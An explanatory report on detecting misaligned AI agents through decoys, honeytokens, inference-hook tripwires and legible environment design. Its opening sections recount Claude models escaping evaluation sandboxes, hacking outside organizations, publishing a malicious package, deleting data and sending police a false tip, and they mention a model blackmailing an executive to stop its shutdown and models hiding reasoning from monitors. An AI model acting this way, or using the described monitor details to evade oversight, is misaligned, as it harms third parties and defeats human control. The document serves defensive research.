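# Designing environments so that misaligned agent behavior is easy to notice

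## Why an agent's misbehavior can go unnoticed

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps with little human input. One example is a coding assistant that reads a bug report, edits the program, runs the tests and submits the change. An agent's environment is everything it can read, call or change. For the coding assistant, this includes a code repository, a command line, some passwords and perhaps the internet. People usually build these environments to make the agent useful, but they can also design them so that an agent that steps outside its task leaves a sign somebody soon notices. Researchers in AI safety and computer security have developed several ways to do this. A group of incidents from 2026 shows what can happen without them.

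### Four break-ins in the log files

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began reviewing the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 test runs, staff found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of outside organizations. In each case the testers had set a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The testers told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which the outside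 firm Irregular had built, left the connection open.

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. The agent missed a set of them. In August, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organization, staff came across that set and found a fourth incident in it, from January. In an alignment assessment that September, Anthropic described a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as serious.

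The records were detailed. Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action. By its 70th, it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and it then took more than a thousand actions trying to get an account there. Fifteen outside machines installed the package in the hour before PyPI removed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names nearly matched, and it downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by accident and tried to abort the exercise, but the abort command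 did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and eventually broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

According to Anthropic, Claude made no attempt to conceal any of this, and staff found the first three incidents within a day of starting to look. Nobody had looked earlier, in part because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open and so had no reason to watch for outside traffic. Nobody monitored the logs in real time, and the first two victims Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions either. There was also a lot to read. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the Mythos 5 transcript alone has nearly 1,900 actions.

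The misbehavior was also hard to notice because the model's assigned task was to break into computers. Anthropic attaches classifiers for dangerous cyber activity to its public models, but leaves them off in such tests because they flag so much. When it tried them on the first three incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. An alarm that reacts to hacking in general can't distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one. It could have helped to set an alarm for any contact with a public address, which in the Mythos 5 run might have gone off more than a thousand actions before the package went out.

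In a smaller case, an Anthropic model used an online form to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this among four kinds of lesser misconduct, as "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model filed the tip on July 18, Anthropic found it on September 28, more than ten weeks later, and the police heard of it on October 7. The police had flagged the tip as spam and never acted on it, but they called the delay unacceptable.

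Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The instructions forbade the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not mention forms. Scanning for web addresses does little to catch a case like this, because the task required visiting websites. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

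### Acts and motives

In this report, a deviation is an action outside what the task and its permissions call for, whatever the motive. If someone asks the coding assistant to fix a rounding error in an invoicing program and it also opens the payroll folder, that is a deviation, even if no harm follows. Misaligned behavior is a deviation that serves an aim the agent's principals (the people it works for) did not give it or would reject. The assistant would be misaligned in this sense if it copied the payroll passwords to keep its access after the job ended. Anthropic uses the word more broadly, to include reckless pursuit of an assigned goal.

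A monitor is a person, program or model that reads records of an agent's actions and raises alarms, such as a second model that reviews the assistant's commands every evening. A tripwire is any sensor that fires when an agent crosses a defined line, such as an alert on outgoing connections from a machine that should have none. A decoy is an object with no legitimate use, placed so that any contact with it is a warning sign. An example is a file of false administrator passwords in a folder that no task requires. A honeypot test is a staged situation that gives an agent a chance to misbehave while testers record what it does. The testers might put the assistant in a mock company and leave the script that grades its work editable.

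Deviations have at least four causes, and excess zeal best fits Mythos 5's behavior. To finish an exercise, the model needed an email address for its PyPI account and a phone number for the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the phone number.

With Opus 4.7, misunderstanding seems the better explanation, and Anthropic found some support for it by replaying the transcript from chosen points with edited evidence. In the unedited replays, the model acted against the real company 69% of the time. Adding a domain record showing that the business was real and years old barely changed the rate (67%). A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. An agent that was mistaken about its permissions would behave this way. Mythos 5 responded differently. At one decision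 point, when given evidence that the internet was real, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but its rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45%. It dropped that route only when told flatly that the host was on the live internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

Planted instructions are text that an outsider leaves where the agent will read it, such as a line in a customer's support ticket that asks for the full customer list. The agent obeys the text as if it came from its principals. Security researchers call this prompt injection. AI safety researchers worry most about another cause, a conflicting aim. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated scenarios and found that models which normally refuse harmful requests sometimes turned to blackmail or corporate espionage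 when their goals required it. In one scenario, Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he called off its shutdown.

An alarm in the environment records what an agent did but not why. A sensor on a payroll folder would log the same line whether the assistant was overeager, confused, hijacked or scheming. Motive is much harder to establish, as Anthropic's handling of its own incidents shows. In July, the company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Six weeks later, after reviewing the same three transcripts, it attributed them to two forms of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Revising the explanation took replays, follow-up questions and attempts to read the model's internal activations,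 while the finding that Mythos 5 published the package has not needed revision. In one experiment, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. Even so, Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

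The cause of misbehavior still matters for the response, because a planted instruction requires cleaning up its source, while a conflicting aim may require withdrawing the model. But a monitor that considers a model's stated motives can be misled by them. Anthropic tested an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. It flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the whole environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

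Reading a model's reasoning can still help a monitor catch misbehavior. In the internal research model's run, the same monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions, and it caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. A different classifier, which checks each action before it runs, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic tentatively attributes the low rate to the run's unusual resemblance to a regular exercise. If so, the environment was partly at fault, because an attack on a stranger left much the same trace as an attack on the practice target.

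### From honeypots to tripwires

Computer security used decoys long before AI safety did. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, investigated a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounting records and found an intruder. He filled a directory with invented documents about missile defense, and the intruder spent long enough reading them for the telephone companies to trace the call. Stoll told the story in *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989). Security staff now call a decoy machine or file a honeypot.

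Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the idea to AI. Bostrom's tripwires are diagnostic checks, run on an AI system possibly without its knowledge, that shut it down if they detect signs of dangerous activity. The book also describes a fake network port that leads to an off switch. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues briefly discussed "trip wires" for reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They suggested deliberately introducing a few plausible vulnerabilities that a system with the right objective would leave alone, and monitoring them so that any exploit alerts the designers and stops the agent. They saw this as a diagnostic and did not expect it to solve reward hacking.

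In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) listed tripwires as one of seven subproblems of confining an advanced AI. They noted that such a system might bypass or remove its tripwires, and suggested that security boundaries inside the container could keep the system from disabling them or learning what they were. They left others to explore which tripwires would be feasible, and at the time there were no agents like today's to test them on.

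### Why interest has grown

Developers have had an easier source of evidence in the chain of thought, the reasoning that current models usually write out before they act, which a monitor can read. That source is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which one can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had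 expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when testers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

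OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. It links the ability to reason without writing to how well the underlying model predicts text, which developers try to improve. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies.

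A monitor that learns less from an agent's reasoning has to rely more on its actions, and the institute's results on monitoring actions are mixed. Its researchers had models try to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused in 64% of all runs, so about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that how much a monitor can detect from an agent's actions depends partly on how the environment is built, and that a barrier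 that takes many steps to cross gives the monitor more evidence.

During one of UK AISI's cyber evaluations, agents that had deliberately been given internet access took sustained action against real people, outside the scope of their task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), before the institute resumed most of its testing, it tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments.

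Designers have four main ways to make misaligned behavior easier to notice. They can plant decoys where no task would send the agent, which raise an alarm if it touches them. They can arrange repositories, tools and logs so that an observer can quickly tell from an agent's ordinary actions what it is trying to do. They can run honeypot tests, which give the agent a staged chance to misbehave before anyone trusts it with a real one. Or they can tell the agent the rules, including what is off limits and that someone is watching, so that it has less room to misunderstand and a breach is easier to recognize.

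## The case for planting decoys

Nobody can list in advance everything a coding agent may legitimately do. To fix one bug, it might read half the repository, install a package, open an old support ticket and delete some files, and a misaligned agent might do the same. A monitor that has to judge whether each action is normal work will often be unsure. Supporters of decoys want to avoid that judgment. If a decoy password opens nothing and no task calls for it, an agent that tries it has gone outside its task, and the monitor can detect this without knowing what the task was.

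*Honeypots for AI Agents*, an essay by someone who has worked in network security since 2005, argues that legitimate agents do too many things for anyone to define legitimate behavior well, but that it is much easier to define one kind of illegitimate behavior, "touching credentials that were never surfaced as part of the task". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, gave an older example (FDD, 2021). Suppose defenders get an alert about odd activity on the account of an employee called Smith. It may be one of dozens that day, so they have to decide whether to investigate it, and then whether it is a break-in. If they get an alert about Jones's account and the organization has no Jones, they know there has been a breach and can respond at once.

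The case for decoys arguably gets stronger as agents improve. In a post on securing agents, Anthropic's engineers write that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around "restrictions nobody thought to write down". A list of forbidden actions covers only the paths its author thought of. Because a decoy is placed at the goal itself, it depends less on predicting how an agent will get there.

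The agent's motive also matters less with decoys. A well-placed false password can expose an agent that is overeager or one that follows planted instructions. The essay adds that it can also expose an agent that somebody has deliberately corrupted.

The definition is exact but narrow. Decoys don't detect an agent that does its damage elsewhere, and operators can plant them only in systems they control. Anthropic, for example, could not have planted one in the Philadelphia police's tip form. A decoy must also have no real use. According to the essay, a developer on a shared machine may find the fake key and try to use it for a real job.

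### What people plant, and what sets it off

A honeytoken is a decoy made of data, such as a false password. A canary token is a honeytoken that sends an alert when someone opens or uses it. MITRE (2021), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, adds that normal users should not be able to see honeytokens, so contact with one is suspicious.

False credentials are the most common decoys. Operators put them where real credentials are usually stored, in the hidden folders that hold cloud and server keys, in configuration files, or in environment variables (named settings that a program inherits when it starts). The alarm normally goes off when someone tries the credential on the service it appears to open. The service logs the attempt, and the person who planted the credential gets a message.

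Defenders put decoy files in shared folders and home directories, under names that suggest valuable contents. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) described a system that generated false tax forms, receipts and account details. Each document carried a beacon, a hidden element that contacted a server when someone opened the file, and the server then emailed the user who had planted it. Beacons depend on the program that opens the document. In the paper's tests, the PDF beacon reported all 11 openings in Adobe's reader and neither of the two in other readers. An AI agent usually extracts a file's text with a command-line tool, which would probably not trigger the beacon either. A file-system monitor that reacts when anything accesses the file looks more reliable for agents, and the 2009 design also included one.

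Dummy database rows can look like customer records, business data or employee logins. *Introduction to Honeytokens*, a guide from the security vendor CrowdStrike, treats any access to them as a sign of intrusion. That seems too strict for an agent that works with the database, since a routine request for all customers would also return the dummy customer. A lookup of that customer by name, or the record's appearance outside the database, would be better evidence. The alert goes to whoever watches the query log or the outgoing traffic.

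Operators can use hostnames, the names of machines on a network, as decoys in two ways. They can give a hostname to a decoy server that no task uses and alert the security staff to any connection. They can also put a recognizable string in the name of a real server where agents should never run. Machine names appear in command prompts and logs, so an agent that gets onto the server will soon read its name, and a check on what the agent reads can detect the string.

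Tools are the newest kind of decoy. Many agents find their tools through configuration entries for MCP servers, which are programs that use a standard protocol to offer agents functions such as searching a mailbox. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests adding entries for servers that nobody needs, along with fake administrator pages. An entry can point to a web address that alerts its owner as soon as anything requests it.

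In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommended decoys to operators of critical infrastructure and to smaller security teams. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) reports that this was the agency's first guidance on deploying them. The agency was concerned about intruders who log in with valid credentials and use the administrative tools already on the machine, so that each of their actions looks legitimate. A misbehaving agent has the same advantage without having to steal credentials.

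*CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of CISA's examples of decoys, including administrator credentials that no one should ever use and a spreadsheet called "Project_Metrics.xlsx" on a monitored share. CISA also recommends breadcrumbs, small references such as a saved connection or a line in a configuration file that lead an intruder to a decoy. It tells organizations to start with the security software they already own, so the cost can be low.

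### One false key, from creation to alert

Suppose an operator wants to monitor a machine where a coding assistant maintains an invoicing program. The program uses no Amazon cloud services, so the assistant has no reason to use an Amazon key. The operator requests one from Canarytokens, an open-source family of honeytokens from the security company Thinkst. Canarytokens creates a real user in an Amazon account and gives the operator that user's access key. An invented key would not work as bait, because Amazon would reject it and Canarytokens could not detect the attempt.

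The operator pastes the key into the file where Amazon's own tools look for credentials. Weeks later, the assistant gets stuck on a task, searches the machine for anything that might help, finds the key and uses it to call an Amazon service. CloudTrail, Amazon's log of account activity, records the call. Canarytokens monitors that log and alerts the operator. According to *Honeypots for AI Agents*, the alert takes minutes to arrive, and an agent can do much more in that time.

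Snare, a newer tool that the essay recommends, shortens the delay. It adds a hook to the machine's command shell that triggers when software looks up the false key, before any request leaves the machine. It plants 18 types of credential at once, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic and entries for MCP servers. Its alerts identify the software and network behind each request, and label the request "Likely AI agent" if it came from a cloud provider. The label is only a rough guide, since many ordinary programs also run in the cloud.

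If a service offers no convenient log, the operator can check the bait account from outside. Bowen and colleagues planted the passwords of Gmail accounts and wrote scripts that logged in and read Gmail's list of the last five visits. The scripts raised an alert if they found an unfamiliar network address. They also raised one if they failed to log in, because a thief might have changed the password, as one intruder in the trial did.

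In all these versions, the operator learns of the deviation after it has happened. The essay accepts this but argues that the alerts are still useful because they show what agents try to access, and therefore where to limit access. However, a fast agent with a live credential may do serious harm before anybody reads the alert.

### Stopping the agent as it reads

Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens*, published by the company's Frontier Red Team on December 3, 2026, describes a way to block the agent as well. The model never opens a file itself. The software around it runs the command and sends the output to the model in the next request, usually with the conversation so far. Anything the agent reads must therefore pass through a request before the model can act on it, so the check is applied there.

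The operator generates random strings and leaves them where the agent should not go. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes*, lists the suggested places: directories outside the files the sandbox shares with the agent, the stored secrets of a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run programs together), the hostnames of servers where agents should never run, and network services outside the agent's assignment. The operator then enters the same strings as refusal strings in an inference hook, a check that runs on each prompt before the model processes it. Customers of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's service for organizations, can do this now.

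If the agent leaves its sandbox and reads one of those places, the command's output contains the string, and the agent's software includes it in its next request to the model. The hook finds the string and returns an error instead of forwarding the request. The output never reaches the model, so the model cannot use it to plan a next step. Later requests will also fail if the conversation still contains the string. If the honeytoken is also a credential, such as an API key or the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the operator can monitor the service it opens and get the usual alert if someone tries to use it.

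This design is triggered when the agent reads the string, while an ordinary canary key is triggered only when it is used, so the string doesn't have to look convincing. It can be gibberish in a file with a dull name, provided that the agent has no legitimate reason to open that directory. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) built Siren, a test made of deliberately weakened sandboxes. Anthropic replayed recorded sessions from Siren and found that honeytokens would have interrupted 93% of the escapes.

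Anthropic recommends at least eight random characters. With upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits, there are 62⁸, or about 218 trillion, strings of that length, so a given one has roughly a 0.5% chance of appearing in a trillion characters of random text. A three-character string would appear frequently. A string can also be too long, because agent software often cuts off long outputs, and the hook can't match a string that has been cut partway through.

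Checking for an exact match takes little compute and is predictable, but outsiders can abuse it. Someone who learns an organization's string can insert it into the organization's prompts and block its work. Each organization's strings apply only to its own traffic, so the damage is limited to that organization, and the operator can restore service by replacing the string with a new one wherever it was planted. Accidental blocks also seem likely. An analyst who pastes an alert's log into Claude to ask for help would presumably trigger one.

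A main agent that delegates work to subagents may see one fail on a honeytoken, mistake the error for a technical fault and try to work around it. To prevent this, Anthropic's reference tool includes the detected string in the subagent's error message. When the main agent's software passes that message on in the next prompt, the hook blocks the main agent too.

The tool is open source, written in Rust, and follows an open specification. It scans a request for honeytokens only if the incoming traffic has a valid signature. According to Anthropic, one processor core can scan hundreds of megabytes a second. Even a very long conversation is only a few megabytes, so the scan should add at most a few hundredths of a second.

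Defenders who face a stranger's agent have no such hook, because they do not control the requests to its model, so some put the obstacle in the decoy itself. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes decoys whose text leads the attacker's model to refuse to continue. This depends on the model having safety training, and the researchers had not yet tested models with that training removed. The canary alerts went off in every case, whether or not the text stopped the model. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, introduces an open-source tool that plants traps and honeytokens made for language-model agents, and reports that its defenses protected all 11 practice machines in its tests.

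### What makes a good decoy

Unlike the random string, most decoys have to attract an intruder. Bowen and colleagues tried to define what that takes, proposing seven properties and giving each a formal condition. They had human insiders in mind, both masqueraders, who use a colleague's account, and traitors, who use their own. To measure believability, for instance, they imagined showing an intruder one decoy and one randomly chosen real document and asking which is real. If the decoy were perfect, the intruder would have exactly a one-half chance of answering correctly.

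| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Believable | An intruder picks out the real document with probability 1/2 |
| Enticing | An intruder is as likely to choose the decoy as the documents they came for |
| Conspicuous | An intruder is likely to come across it after few actions; a file on the desktop takes none |
| Detectable | Contact raises an alert with at least a set probability, ideally 1 |
| Variable | An intruder who has seen every earlier decoy still has only a 1/2 chance with the next |
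| Non-interfering | Legitimate users reach their own documents as reliably as they did before |
| Differentiable | A legitimate user picks out the real document with probability 1 |

Several of these properties conflict. A conspicuous decoy with an enticing name will also attract the folder owner's attention. More decoys make it likelier that an intruder touches one, but they clutter the folder for everyone else. The sharpest conflict is between the first property and the last. An intruder must be unable to tell that a document is a decoy, while the owner must find it obvious, which is possible only if the owner knows something the intruder doesn't. A person usually does, because people tend to remember which files are theirs. Even so, Bowen and colleagues considered it an unsolved design problem to give users an easy way to tell decoys from real documents.

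That solution mostly fails with AI agents, because the legitimate user and the potential intruder are the same model. If an operator tells the agent which files are decoys so that it can work around them, the agent also learns what to avoid if it misbehaves. The obvious alternative is to use the task to separate honest work from theft. If the decoy sits where the assignment never leads, an agent that keeps to its assignment doesn't need to recognize it. Anthropic's design works this way, which is why the decoy's location matters much more there than its content. This approach works less well for an agent with a broad task, such as "find out why the server is slow", which may justify looking almost anywhere.

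Bowen and colleagues suggested that a decoy file's tempting name could matter more than convincing content, because an intruder often has to open a file to judge it, and by then the alarm has gone off. They set up decoy machines and posted the login details on web forums, and twenty visitors came in the first week. The first few files that almost every visitor opened included some of the planted ones, which had names like "stolen passwords" and "credit card". Five visitors set off an alarm by using or changing a planted credential. Some of the others may have been merely curious, but the researchers had no way to tell. The trial shows that crude bait attracts people who go looking for trouble on an open machine. It is weak evidence about traitors, whom it did not test, and weaker still about AI models, where a capable agent's chances of spotting a decoy are clearly important.

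CISA's criteria are more practical. As Zorz reports them, an effective tripwire reflects what likely adversaries do, differs from normal behavior, produces an event that existing monitoring can detect, and has a clear response procedure. The 2009 list doesn't include a response procedure, and it should. Anthropic's transcripts recorded its four break-ins in detail, but nobody acted on them for months. CISA also warns that a decoy must not give an intruder a way into real systems. A fake administrator account with real privileges, for example, would give an intruder that access.

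### Making false credentials look real

An alarm triggered by the use of a decoy works only if an agent tries the decoy. Writing convincing decoys by hand takes time, and templates produce keys with generic labels that a careful reader would doubt. Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to automate the work. One focuses on the names around a credential, and the other on the characters in it.

*PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) starts from a profile of the organization covering its web domain, service and team names, database software, and cloud region. The generator works these details into every field of the decoy token. For example, an Amazon key for an invented payments company, payflow.io, comes with a role name like "payflow_payments_api_deploy" instead of the generic administrator role a template would use. The method needs no outside language model, so organizations can run it on networks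 with no internet connection.

The paper scores realism with a weighted sum, B = 0.20 S_v + 0.30 S_c + 0.20 S_n + 0.30 S_h. S_v measures whether the format is valid, S_c how well the token fits the organization, and S_n whether its mixture of random and readable text resembles that of real credentials. S_h stands for acceptance by human experts. Each runs from 0 to 1. Weinberg generated 32 tokens with PHANTOM and 32 from templates, covering eight types of credential at four invented organizations. The PHANTOM tokens averaged 0.778 and the template tokens 0.576. The two sets hardly differed on format (0.876 and 0.842), but PHANTOM's scored much higher on fit with the organization (0.705 and 0.396). The paper concludes that template decoys lack context.

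The score can't establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. No human expert looked at the tokens. S_h is a formula that gives S_c a weight of 0.55, so fit with the organization accounts for about 46% of the total once both routes are counted. S_c rises when a token contains the organization's own terms, which PHANTOM inserts, so the generator and the test share the same idea of realism. The paper's most striking result, human acceptance of 100% against 6.2%, is the share of tokens with a total score of at least 0.65. The three secret-scanning programs that flagged PHANTOM's tokens less often were also simulated, and one of them looked for the organization's terms too. Weinberg calls for a larger study with real security professionals. Until someone runs one, PHANTOM is better evidence for a method of writing decoys than for how convincing they are.

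In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) count how often each character follows each other character in a set of real credentials, with a separate table for each credential format. They add random noise to the counts, then generate new strings from the noisy table. The noise provides differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing any one real credential changes the probability of any given table by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more noise. The generator therefore reveals little about any single real credential. More noise also makes the generated strings somewhat less realistic, because the counts resemble the originals less.

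They judge realism by trying to tell the decoys from real credentials. The tests look at the randomness of the characters, the likelihood of each character pair, the format and the runs of digits, and a small neural network also tries to separate the two groups. They note that passing shows only that these tests found no difference. This is still less circular than PHANTOM's approach, since real credentials set the standard. But a table of character pairs contains no information about payflow.io, so it can produce a convincing key that sits under an unconvincing label, and an operator might reasonably want both methods.

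Chauhan and Revankar use their honeytokens against planted instructions that try to make an agent reveal its passwords. The real credentials stay in a separate store that only the tool software reads, and the model sees decoys instead. The decoys don't interfere with the agent's work because it doesn't need to handle passwords itself. A detector scans what the agent writes and raises an alarm if a honeytoken appears, possibly in altered form.

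Because the match can be approximate, the detector needs a threshold for how close counts as a match. The paper uses conformal calibration to set this threshold from data. The researchers run the detector on held-out harmless outputs, record the scores, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share α of such outputs would exceed it. The guarantee holds as long as future harmless outputs resemble the held-out ones. In a small set of scenarios, the method reached 0.998 on a target of 0.99, compared with 0.984 for a threshold chosen by hand. Precision and recall were perfect with both thresholds, so the main gain was that nobody had to tune the detector.

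Chauhan and Revankar also give a formula for how many decoys to plant. Suppose m real credentials and k honeytokens are visible, an attacker who can't tell them apart takes one at random, and the detector misses a leaked honeytoken with probability β. The chance of detection is then k/(m + k) × (1 − β). With two real keys, eight decoys and a 1% miss rate, the chance is about 79%. Another ten decoys would raise it only to 89%, so the returns diminish quickly. The estimate no longer holds if anything in the environment shows which key a real tool uses, and Chauhan and Revankar treat such a clue as a deployment error. The prototype also doesn't check the structured arguments that agents pass to their tools, where agents often use credentials. They call this a severe blind spot and recommend applying the same scan to every tool call before it goes out.

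## The case for legible environments: the theory of goal recognition design

A decoy such as a fake key does not expose an agent that copies customer records without accessing the key. The alternative is a legible environment, where an agent's normal actions soon show what it is trying to do. If fixing a setting and copying customer data start with different actions, an observer can tell which the agent is doing from the first log entry.

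The main advantage of this approach is that it requires no secrecy or deception. The evidence comes from steps the agent has to take to reach its goal, so the designer can publish the whole layout and even show it to the agent. Every session also produces evidence.

A mathematical theory of legible environments has existed for more than a decade. It comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions. Researchers there had long studied goal recognition, which means inferring an agent's goal while watching it act. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) studied how to design the environment beforehand to make this easier. They asked how long an agent could act in a given environment without revealing its goal, and how to shorten that time while changing the environment as little as possible. Their main example was an airport, but they also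 listed intrusion detection as a possible use.

### How long a goal can stay hidden

In this theory, an environment consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a list of possible goals. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal. If every action counts equally, the optimal plans for a goal are the shortest ones. Π*(G) is the set of optimal plans for goal G. A prefix of a plan is its first few actions.

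A sequence of actions π is a shared prefix if there are two different goals, G′ and G″, such that π begins some plan in Π*(G′) and also some plan in Π*(G″). An observer who has seen only π can't tell which of the two goals the agent has. Worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd, is the length of the longest such sequence:

wcd = max { |π| : π is a shared prefix }

where |π| is the number of actions in π. A low wcd is good for the observer. Once the observer has seen more than wcd actions, at most one goal on the list still fits. The ambiguity also can't come back later, because every prefix of a shared prefix is itself shared.

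In the airport example, a passenger enters a five-by-five grid in the middle of the bottom row. The gates for domestic flights are in the top left corner and those for international flights are in the top right. The passenger moves one cell at a time, up, down or sideways. Each corner is six moves away, four up and two to the side, and these can come in any order, so there are 15 shortest routes to each. A passenger who turns left immediately reveals the goal, but one who walks straight up can take four steps before having to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is 4.

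A single barrier in front of the entrance fixes this by blocking the first upward move, so every passenger on a shortest route must start by going left or right. Both gates are still six moves away, with five shortest routes to each, but wcd is now 0 because the first step reveals which gate the passenger is heading for.

In larger environments it takes too long to compare every plan for every goal. Keren and colleagues found a shortcut that uses an ordinary planning program. They imagine two agents, one for each goal, that start together, and they subtract a small discount ε from the agents' combined step count for every step the two take together. In the airport, the two trips take 12 steps in total, so the discounted count is 12 − kε if the agents share k steps. The joint plan with the lowest count keeps them together for as long as possible, and the number of shared steps is the wcd.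 The discount has to be small enough that neither agent takes a detour to share more steps. In this grid any ε below 1/6 works, because the discounts then can't add up to one extra step. With more than two goals, the program repeats the calculation for each pair and takes the largest result.

### What a designer can change

In the 2014 version, the designer can only remove actions. If A is the set of all actions and R the set removed, the problem is to

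minimize ( wcd(A ∖ R), |R| ), subject to C*(G) staying the same for every goal G

where C*(G) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G. The designer first gets wcd as low as possible and then, among the solutions that achieve this, chooses the one that removes the fewest actions. The condition protects the users, since no barrier may make anyone's shortest trip longer.

*Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) added a design budget, which limits the number of changes, and allowed four kinds of change.

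| Change | In the airport grid | Possible counterpart in software |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an action | Put a barrier between two cells | Delete a credential that serves every purpose |
| Add a condition to an action | Make a passenger fetch a key from a corner before reaching the gate | Require a ticket number before a data export |
| Place a sensor | Put a camera on a cell that had none | Log database connections |
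| Refine a sensor | Report the exact cell and not just the zone | Record which credential opened each connection |

Redesign doesn't always help. In the 2014 tests on standard planning problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each, removing actions lowered worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) in 47% of the problems in one grid domain, 21% in another, 14% in delivery logistics, and 9% in stacking blocks. In the other problems, the search found no removal that made the goals easier to tell apart without making one of them harder to reach.

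The 2019 tests included an intrusion-detection domain, which is closer to what concerns people who run AI agents. With every action visible and attackers taking the shortest path, the average wcd was already low, at 1.1 steps, and removing actions or adding conditions didn't reduce it in any of the problems. When the researchers hid some of the actions from the observer, the average rose to 3.5. Restrictions still didn't help, but adding up to four sensors lowered wcd in 71% of the problems. These were small benchmark problems, so the percentages may not carry over to a real network, but the results suggest that where attackers have few routes, an operator may gain more from better logs than from further restrictions.

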